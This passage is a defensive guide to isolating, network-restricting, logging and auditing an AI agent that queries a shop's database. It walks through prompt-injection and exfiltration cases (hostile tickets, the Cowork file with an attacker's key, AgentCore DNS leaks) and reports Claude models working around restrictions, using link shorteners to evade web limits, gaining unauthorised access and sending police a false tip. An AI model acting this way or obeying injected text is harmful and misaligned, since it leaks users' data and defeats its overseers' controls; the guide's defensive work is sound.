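Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, for access to files, memory and the network. It requests this access through system calls. Levels of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's code can reach. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares the common options:

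| Where the code runs | What it shares with the host | What an attacker needs to get out | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | Memory, files, passwords and network | Nothing, since there is no barrier | None |
| In a container | The kernel | A kernel flaw or a careless setting | Small |
| In a container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel | A flaw in gVisor, then usually another in the kernel | None for pure calculation, large for programs that open many files |
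| In a virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | A flaw in that software | Slower start, more memory |

DeepAnalyze, one of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, runs the code its model writes inside the agent's own process. A container gives the code a separate view of files, processes and the network, but the code's system calls still go to the host's kernel. gVisor intercepts these calls and handles most of them itself. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host.

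NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation and says gVisor may offer weaker protection. Anthropic rates both as excellent when set up correctly, and notes that a virtual machine is only as secure as the software that runs it. Neither company gives test results that would settle which is more secure.

The settings matter at every level. This command starts a fairly strict container for the shop's Python code:

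```bash
docker run --runtime=runsc --network none --read-only \
  --cap-drop ALL --user 1000:1000 \
  --pids-limit 50 --memory 1g --cpus 1 \
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=100m refund-analysis
```

The sandbox uses gVisor (`runsc`), blocks network access, prevents changes to the installed files and runs the code without administrator rights. It also limits memory, processor use and the number of processes. The code can write only to a 100-megabyte temporary folder, which is deleted when the container stops.

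### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Isolation doesn't protect secrets that the operator puts inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that even a read-only folder can expose settings files with database passwords, cloud credentials or private keys. The shop is safer if it copies in only the query results that the code needs.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026 in which the model's own defences did little to prevent data theft. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, what looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are designed to detect instructions that conflict with the user's wishes, but the user had supplied these instructions. Anthropic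 concludes that only file restrictions and network controls would have prevented the theft.

Developers often pass passwords to a program in environment variables, which are settings the operating system gives the program when it starts. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* calls this reasonable when only the company's own code runs in a container, but an agent's code can print the passwords. A separate program outside the sandbox can instead hold the passwords and add them to approved requests.

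Programs on many cloud machines can also get credentials from a metadata service, an internal address that gives out temporary credentials for the machine's role, the set of permissions it runs with. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that code in Amazon's AgentCore sandbox could obtain such credentials. BeyondTrust (2026), which sells access-control software, found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket and stored secret in the customer's account.

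In February 2026 AWS began requiring a session token for metadata requests from newly deployed agents. This helps if an attacker can only trick an agent into opening a URL. But code running on the machine can request the token itself, so the sandbox should have no access to the metadata service or, failing that, a role with almost no permissions.

### What a container changed in tests

Wang and colleagues tested 150 hijacking inputs on four open-source agents and recorded how far each one got. Of the four agents, only DB-GPT ran code in a Docker container.

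| Farthest effect | DB-GPT | DataInterpreter | DeepAnalyze | LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 76.0% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| One reply | 10.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
| Later replies in the session | 18.7% | 8.0% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| The container or agent's runtime | 11.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The host, the network or files outside the workspace | 0% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 4.7% |

On DB-GPT, 17 attacks reached the container and none escaped it. On the other agents, between 4 and 14 attacks reached the host, the network or outside files. DB-GPT still had the highest share of successful hijacks, so the container did not make hijacking rarer. Of DB-GPT's 61 successful hijacks, 44 affected only the agent's replies or its plans for the session, which a container doesn't protect.

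The comparison supports the use of containers, but it can't show how much of the difference they caused, because the agents also differ in other ways. DeepAnalyze uses its own small model, while the other three use DeepSeek-V3.2. LAMBDA has an extra step that catches malformed actions, and DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database. A better test would run the same agent with and without its container. Even if the 17 contained attacks were independent, the true escape rate could be as high as 16%, at the 95% confidence level. A test with fixed inputs is also weak evidence about an attacker who keeps looking for a way out of Docker.

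### Controlling outgoing traffic

Egress control limits which network connections may leave a system. NVIDIA treats it as mandatory for agents. The safest starting point is to block all outbound connections, then allow only the destinations the task requires.

Suppose the shop's Python code needs exchange rates from one website. The operator can block every connection from the sandbox except the one to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved requests. The proxy's allowlist contains only the exchange-rate site. The network itself has to enforce the block, because some programs ignore the setting that tells them to use a proxy.

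If the proxy checks only the site name that a program gives when opening an encrypted connection, the program may be able to name an approved site and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check the whole request, but the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, which the operator has to maintain.

An approved destination can still receive stolen data, as in ForcedLeak. Anthropic describes a leak from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, which runs code in a virtual machine. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent used the key to upload the user's files through Anthropic's service, which the allowlist had to permit for Cowork to work. Anthropic fixed this by making a proxy reject every key except the one issued for that session. It now treats an allowed domain as permission to use every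 function available there.

DNS lookups also need careful control, and NVIDIA recommends sending them only to designated, trusted servers. In AgentCore, the sandbox's own DNS server forwarded lookups for any public name. Unit 42 and BeyondTrust both used this to get data out of a mode that AWS had described as completely isolated. A trusted server helps only if it also refuses to look up names that the operator has not approved.

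AWS took more than seven months to close this route for good:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the problem |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deployed a fix, which it later withdrew |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS said it would change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS blocked the leak |

BeyondTrust praised the strong isolation of the virtual machines underneath AgentCore. Anthropic found its virtual machines and gVisor dependable, but the proxy it had written itself failed. In both cases the attack used a connection that the service permitted, so isolating the code more strongly would not have stopped it. An operator who already uses gVisor or a virtual machine will probably gain more from checking the network rules than from adding another layer of isolation.

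A sandbox setting may allow more than its name suggests. AWS's *Resource management* now says that AgentCore's "Sandbox" mode gives limited access to AWS services, including S3 file storage. AWS's own compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any code sandbox in that mode. A sandbox passes only if the customer connects it to a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS that the customer controls.

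AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* explains how such a network connects an agent to a database. The agent gets a private address and has no internet access by default. A firewall rule lets it open connections to the database on one port, and a matching rule lets the database accept them. The database therefore needs no public address. If the agent also needs S3, the operator can limit the connection to named buckets, because an attacker can have a bucket there too.

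### Why agents should not share a runtime

A sandbox can protect the host without protecting agents from each other. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes such a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer-service chatbots. Developers can add Python code to these chatbots, and all the chatbots in a customer project that used this feature ran their code in the same Google-managed environment.

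Varonis, a data security company, found that the code could change files in this environment, including the one that ran everyone's code. A person with permission to edit one chatbot could therefore take control of all the others that shared the environment. They could read the conversations and write replies that seemed to come from the chatbot, such as a request to sign in again. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack did not involve fooling a model.

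The environment also had open internet access. Customers could put a Google security perimeter around their project to keep data in, but the code ran outside it. The code could also get credentials for one of Google's own service accounts from a metadata service, although that account had few privileges.

An attack would have left few traces. Google's logs did not record the changed file or the code inside it, and customers couldn't inspect the environment. The attacker could then restore the chatbot's original code, so its settings page would look normal while the altered file kept running. Customers could still look for failed requests with error messages from unfamiliar code, and for unusual edits to their chatbots. But such an edit might be the only sign of the attack, and customers would have to tell it apart from legitimate edits.

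Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June, and Varonis knows of no attacks before then. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* found no CVE number or separate Google advisory, so the technical details come from Varonis. A search may turn up INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), which describes a different Dialogflow flaw that Google patched in March.

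The shop's refund agent therefore shouldn't share a runtime with a public support chatbot, even if both belong to the same company. Each request should also get a new sandbox, which the software deletes afterwards. Otherwise one manager's files, or code left behind by a hostile ticket, may still be there when the next manager asks a question. Separate sandboxes can run on the same computer. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) run three agents in three gVisor sandboxes and also sandbox the models and the chat server.

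### Leaks that bypass the sandbox

A sandbox doesn't block images in the agent's answer, because the manager's browser loads them, as in SalesBleed. The chat application and browser need their own rules for images and links. NVIDIA recommends in another article that the application also show the full address before a user opens a link. Microsoft (2025) uses fixed rules to block known exfiltration methods, separately from its attempts to detect prompt injection.

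Data can also leave in an ordinary answer. NVIDIA's security testers found that strict egress control slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to do everything through the agent. But they could often still lead the agent through harmless-looking troubleshooting steps until it printed passwords in its chat answer, which the network had to let through. Keeping passwords out of the agent's reach would have stopped this, as would keeping unauthorised users away from the agent.

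Some products put only part of the agent in a sandbox. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers individual commands but not other parts of a session, such as MCP servers. A sandbox around the shop's Python code has no effect on its SQL, which runs in the database under the login's permissions.

### A placement for the shop's agent

The shop could separate the components like this:

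```text
manager's browser --- chat page ---+
                                   |
scheduler -------------------------+--- agent software

|

+--- code sandbox

+--- query tool --- database

+--- email tool --- mail server

+--- proxy -------- model provider
```

The network blocks every connection that is not in this table:

| Connection | What may pass |
|---|---|
| Browser to chat page | Questions from signed-in managers, and answers without outside images or links |
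| Chat page to agent software | The question and the manager's verified identity |
| Scheduler to agent software | The fixed request for the Monday summary |
| Agent software to code sandbox | Code and selected query results going in, and text or a chart coming back |
| Agent software to query tool | SQL and the identity it should run under |
| Query tool to database | Read-only queries, over a private connection on one port |
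| Agent software to email tool | The text of a summary, but no address |
| Email tool to mail server | Messages to a fixed list of managers |
| Agent software to proxy | Requests to the model |
| Proxy to model provider | The same requests, with the shop's own key added |
| Each component to a log store | New log entries, with no right to read or change old ones |

The code sandbox has no network connection, not even for DNS lookups. The agent software passes data in and out of it through a local channel. Only the query tool holds the database password, and only the proxy holds the key for the model. The proxy rejects any request with any other key. The proxy and the email tool look up only the external hostnames they need. No component that handles customer text can reach a metadata service.

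If a hostile ticket makes the agent write Python that uploads payment records, the upload fails because the sandbox has no network access. If the ticket makes the model put the records in an image URL, the chat page removes the image before the browser can load it. The email tool has no recipient field, so the agent can't use it to send the records to an address in the ticket.

The ticket can still cause the model to write a false summary or to include payment records in an email sent to every manager on the list. This design also sends every ticket and query result that the model reads to the model provider. A shop that can't accept this would have to run a model on its own network.

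### What isolation costs

How much a sandbox slows code depends on what the code does. By Anthropic's figures, gVisor barely slows pure calculation, makes simple system calls about half as fast, and can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. The shop's code only reads one set of query results and calculates, so gVisor should slow it little. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time that model calls take. AWS warns that connecting to a private network can make sessions slower to start.

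AWS charges for data that passes through a NAT gateway, which lets a private network reach the internet. A direct private connection to S3 is free and avoids this charge. Staff also have to update decrypting proxies and allowlists when a legitimate destination changes.

Isolation reduces the agent's usefulness most when answering a question requires something from outside the sandbox. The shop's sandbox can't download a missing Python library or look up a competitor's prices. The operator can install common libraries in advance and provide a separate tool for approved outside data. Deleting the sandbox after each request also prevents a manager from resuming a half-finished analysis the next day, unless the software saves the files elsewhere.

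Isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic originally ran all of Cowork's agent inside a virtual machine, so the product stopped working when the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside but kept the code it runs inside. Customers' security software still couldn't monitor activity in the virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

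A sandbox can also make an agent more convenient. Claude Code used to ask for approval before writing files, running commands or using the network, and users approved about 93% of requests. After Anthropic added a sandbox that blocked network access by default, requests fell by 84%. For the shop, fixed limits make more sense than approvals because most managers can't judge whether Python code is safe.

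## What should be logged and reviewed, and what can an audit detect?

Even with its components separated and its network closed, the shop could still email payment records to every manager on the list because of a hostile ticket. The database's own log would do little to reveal this. PostgreSQL can record each query with its time and login:

```text
2026-11-30 08:00:41  refund_agent
SELECT product, amount, refunded_on FROM payments;
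```

A log entry can record a valid query from a valid login without showing whether a manager wanted the data or text in a ticket led the model to retrieve it. The entry may also omit which rows the database returned and where they went next. In joint guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies, from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warn that such legitimate-looking logs delay detection.

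### Linking a query to its cause

The agent's software can give every request a number, which each component adds to its log entries. The query tool can put the number in a comment at the start of the SQL, so that it also appears in the database's log. The model shouldn't choose the number, because planted text could make it reuse another request's number.

David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. The six agencies also recommend recording changes to privileges and what information the agent retrieved. For a database agent, that means logging the ticket number of every ticket whose text entered the context. When the agent retrieves only totals, logging the query and its result is enough.

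Here is an invented record of one Monday summary:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | R-207, "Summarise last week's refund complaints", from the scheduler at 08:00:00 |
| Identity | `refund_agent`, with no user present; Anna set up the job |
| Versions | The model, instructions and permissions in use that day |
| First query, 08:00:09 | `SELECT ticket_id, product, body FROM tickets WHERE opened_on >= '2026-11-23'` |
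| Rows returned | 42, tickets 9120 to 9161 |
| Second query, 08:00:41 | `SELECT product, amount, refunded_on FROM payments` |
| Rows returned | 2,140, with three columns |
| Outgoing connections | Three to the model provider, one to the mail server |
| Output | An email to six managers, containing a summary and 2,140 payment rows |

Only the first query fits the request, because summarizing complaints doesn't require retrieving every payment. The model ran the second query just after reading 42 tickets. A reviewer who opened those tickets might find that number 9147 contains a sentence addressed to the model.

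That still wouldn't prove that the ticket caused the query, because models also make mistakes without an attacker. The reviewer could rerun the request on an isolated copy, with and without ticket 9147. Each version would need more than one run, because an agent may act differently on identical prompts, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. They also recommend comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation.

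### What alarms catch and what they miss

Software can search these records for signs of an attack:

| What sets off the alarm | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual table or number of rows | A complaint summary that reads all of `payments` | Theft of a few rows at a time |
| A query that doesn't fit the request | The same query, even if managers often use `payments` for other work | An attack during a task that needs the same data |
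| A decoy record in the output | Copying of a large part of a table | Theft of selected rows or totals |
| A high total for one session or user | Many small queries that add up | Several accounts working together |
| A refused query or blocked connection | An attacker finding out what works | An attack that uses only permitted actions |

A practitioner quoted in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) says attackers can easily avoid alarms based on how fast queries arrive. These alarms should work better on the Monday job, which does much the same thing every week, than on managers' varied questions.

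Refused calls may be a more useful signal. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed calls could reveal it early. Tight permissions strengthen this signal, because the database then refuses a query for customers' names that it would answer for a login with broad access. But an attacker who has practised on another company's agent may not trigger any refusals.

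A decoy record is a fake entry that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The shop could add invented customers with email addresses that it controls. A message to one of those addresses would show that the record had leaked, even if every other alarm missed it. If a thief copies rows at random, the earlier formula for repeated attack attempts gives the chance of taking at least one decoy, where *p* is the share of the table copied and *n* is the number of decoys.

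If a table contains 20 decoy records, a thief who copies 10% of the table has an 88% chance of taking at least one, but a thief who copies 1% has an 18% chance. Legitimate queries that cover all customers also read the decoys, so the alarm should trigger only when a decoy appears in an answer, an email or other outgoing traffic.

Deciding whether a query fits a request takes judgement, and even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose managers make 5,000 requests a month and one of them triggers an attack. A check that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would raise about 50 false alarms a month, and only about one alarm in 57 would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take more than eight hours a month.

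None of these alarms would detect a false rule for counting refunds in a supplier's file, because the agent would still read the usual tables and write to the usual people. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend checking critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. The shop could calculate the refund total with a fixed query each week and compare it with the agent's figure.

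### How long detection can take

Logs are useful only if someone reviews them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and working around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

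On 18 July, while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, written as if by a possible witness. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions banned creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms.

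Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says the police found the tip in their own records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it.

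No attacker was involved, and the model wasn't analysing a database, so the shop can't use the 72 days to estimate how long it would take to notice a theft. But the gap in the instructions matters for any agent, because an audit that searches only for broken rules can miss a harmful action that no rule prohibits, such as emailing too much data to an approved manager. An attacker may also try to hide the action, which nobody did in Philadelphia.

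Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its review as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The shop's logging system should therefore raise an alarm when an agent is refused a query and then tries to reach the same data another way. In some of Anthropic's cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool, so a log of outgoing connections should include the final destination as well as the first address.

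An audit can also miss an incident because it leaves out the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which a misconfiguration connected models to the open internet and the models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including one from January that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across this set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

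Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This shows that a filter that takes little compute, followed by a closer review, can cover an archive of this size. It gives less assurance about attacks on a database agent, because they might involve only the usual tables and an approved email.

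### Stopping an action before it happens

The shop's email left within seconds of the second query, so even a reviewer who read the log that afternoon could only have limited the consequences. To prevent a leak, the check has to finish before the action runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

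The shop could do the same with a rule that holds any email containing more than 100 payment rows. It could also delay the Monday email by an hour so that somebody can respond to alarms before it is sent. An hour's delay matters little for a weekly report, but would make a chat answer almost useless.

### Protecting the log, and the people in it

An attacker who can edit the logs can hide data theft. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an insider who asks a patch-installing agent to "clean up" the firewall logs too, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries.

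The shop's log store already accepts only new entries. It can also make tampering visible by storing a hash with each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, which changes if the data changes. Each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,\text{entry}_i)$$

If someone alters an old entry, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. The shop has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else, or an attacker with full control could recalculate the whole chain. The chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. To find missing events, the shop can compare its records with the database's own log. A query in the database log with no matching request may mean that someone is using the agent's password outside the agent.

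A log that stores every context in full is also a second copy of the customers' data, so anyone who can read it can see names and payments that database permissions would have hidden from them. The shop could store only ticket numbers, but then the evidence would be lost if someone edited or deleted the ticket. A reasonable compromise is to keep the ticket text encrypted for a limited time, with a key that few people can use, and to keep the ticket numbers and queries for longer.

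The shop may want a model to help review thousands of log entries. But the entries include the hostile ticket, which could contain text claiming that the session was harmless. The reviewing model therefore needs the same limits as a quarantined model: no tools, and answers only from a fixed list. The shop can first show it the queries, row counts and destinations without the ticket text. It should also let the model raise alarms but never cancel one from a fixed rule. At worst, a planted sentence could then hide a problem that the rules had missed or cause a false alarm. Anthropic's use of Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts doesn't show how well models resist such text, because none of the four incidents involved an attacker trying to fool the reviewer.

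### What can a person usefully approve?

Human approval helps only if the person can tell a good request from a bad one:

| Proposed action | What the screen has to show | Can a manager judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email a report to a new person | The full address, text and attachments | Usually |
| Issue a refund | The customer, original payment and amount | Yes, after reading the ticket |
| Run a complicated query | The tables, columns and number of rows | Partly |
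| Run Python code | All the code | Rarely |

The software should build this screen from the tool call itself. If the model writes the description, a hostile ticket can influence what the manager reads. Supabase also warns against the "Always Approve" option, which removes the check for later calls.

There is little measured evidence on how well approval works. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But most of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate doesn't measure how often users would catch a dangerous one. An operator could measure this by occasionally inserting a test request that users should refuse but that would do no harm if approved.

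If people get fewer approval requests, they should be able to give each one more attention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say approval should be reserved for actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The shop's agent can only read data and email a fixed list of recipients, so it might ask for approval only when a message contains individual payments.

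### Responding to a leak

Once the shop suspects a leak, it has to stop the scheduler and the email tool as well as the chat page, or the next run may read the same ticket. It also has to disable the agent's login. In PostgreSQL, this takes two steps, because blocking new connections doesn't close existing ones:

```sql
ALTER ROLE refund_agent NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
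WHERE usename = 'refund_agent';
```

If the agent also uses managers' own identities, the shop has to cancel the managers' tokens too. It should copy the ticket and the logs before removing anything. Meanwhile, the old program with its five fixed queries can produce the Monday summary.

The shop then has to find every other run that read the ticket. If the log stores context sources in a table, this takes one query:

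```sql
SELECT request_id, read_at
FROM context_sources
WHERE table_name = 'tickets' AND row_id = 9147
ORDER BY read_at;
```

For each request, the record shows what the agent read after the ticket and what it sent out. Staff also need to check stored summaries, search indexes and the agent's memory for copies of the ticket's text, since a later run could read them.

Recording the returned rows is most valuable here. In the Monday example, the record limits the possible leak to 2,140 payments and 42 tickets. Without it, the shop might have to assume that the attacker got everything the login could read. The number of people affected also matters legally. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A leak that nobody detects can therefore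 go unreported for months without breaking that deadline.

### Official advice and legal duties

Most official guidance on agents is advisory. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May. The guidance recommends detailed logs, live monitoring, several independent monitoring systems and tested incident response plans. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Letting an agent read customers' payment records is hard to reconcile with that advice, even if the agent's logs are good.

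David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is also advice. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes hijacking an agent's goals and exploiting people's trust in agents among its top ten risks for agentic applications. The list has no legal force. Under SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, audit records should show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who was involved. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies but voluntary for most private companies.

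The EU AI Act requires record-keeping only for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to log events automatically (Article 12), and the companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so companies need to check which date applies to them.

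The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit probably is. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require the log to identify each database row the model read. A company could therefore meet the record-keeping duty and still be unable to find the ticket that caused a leak.
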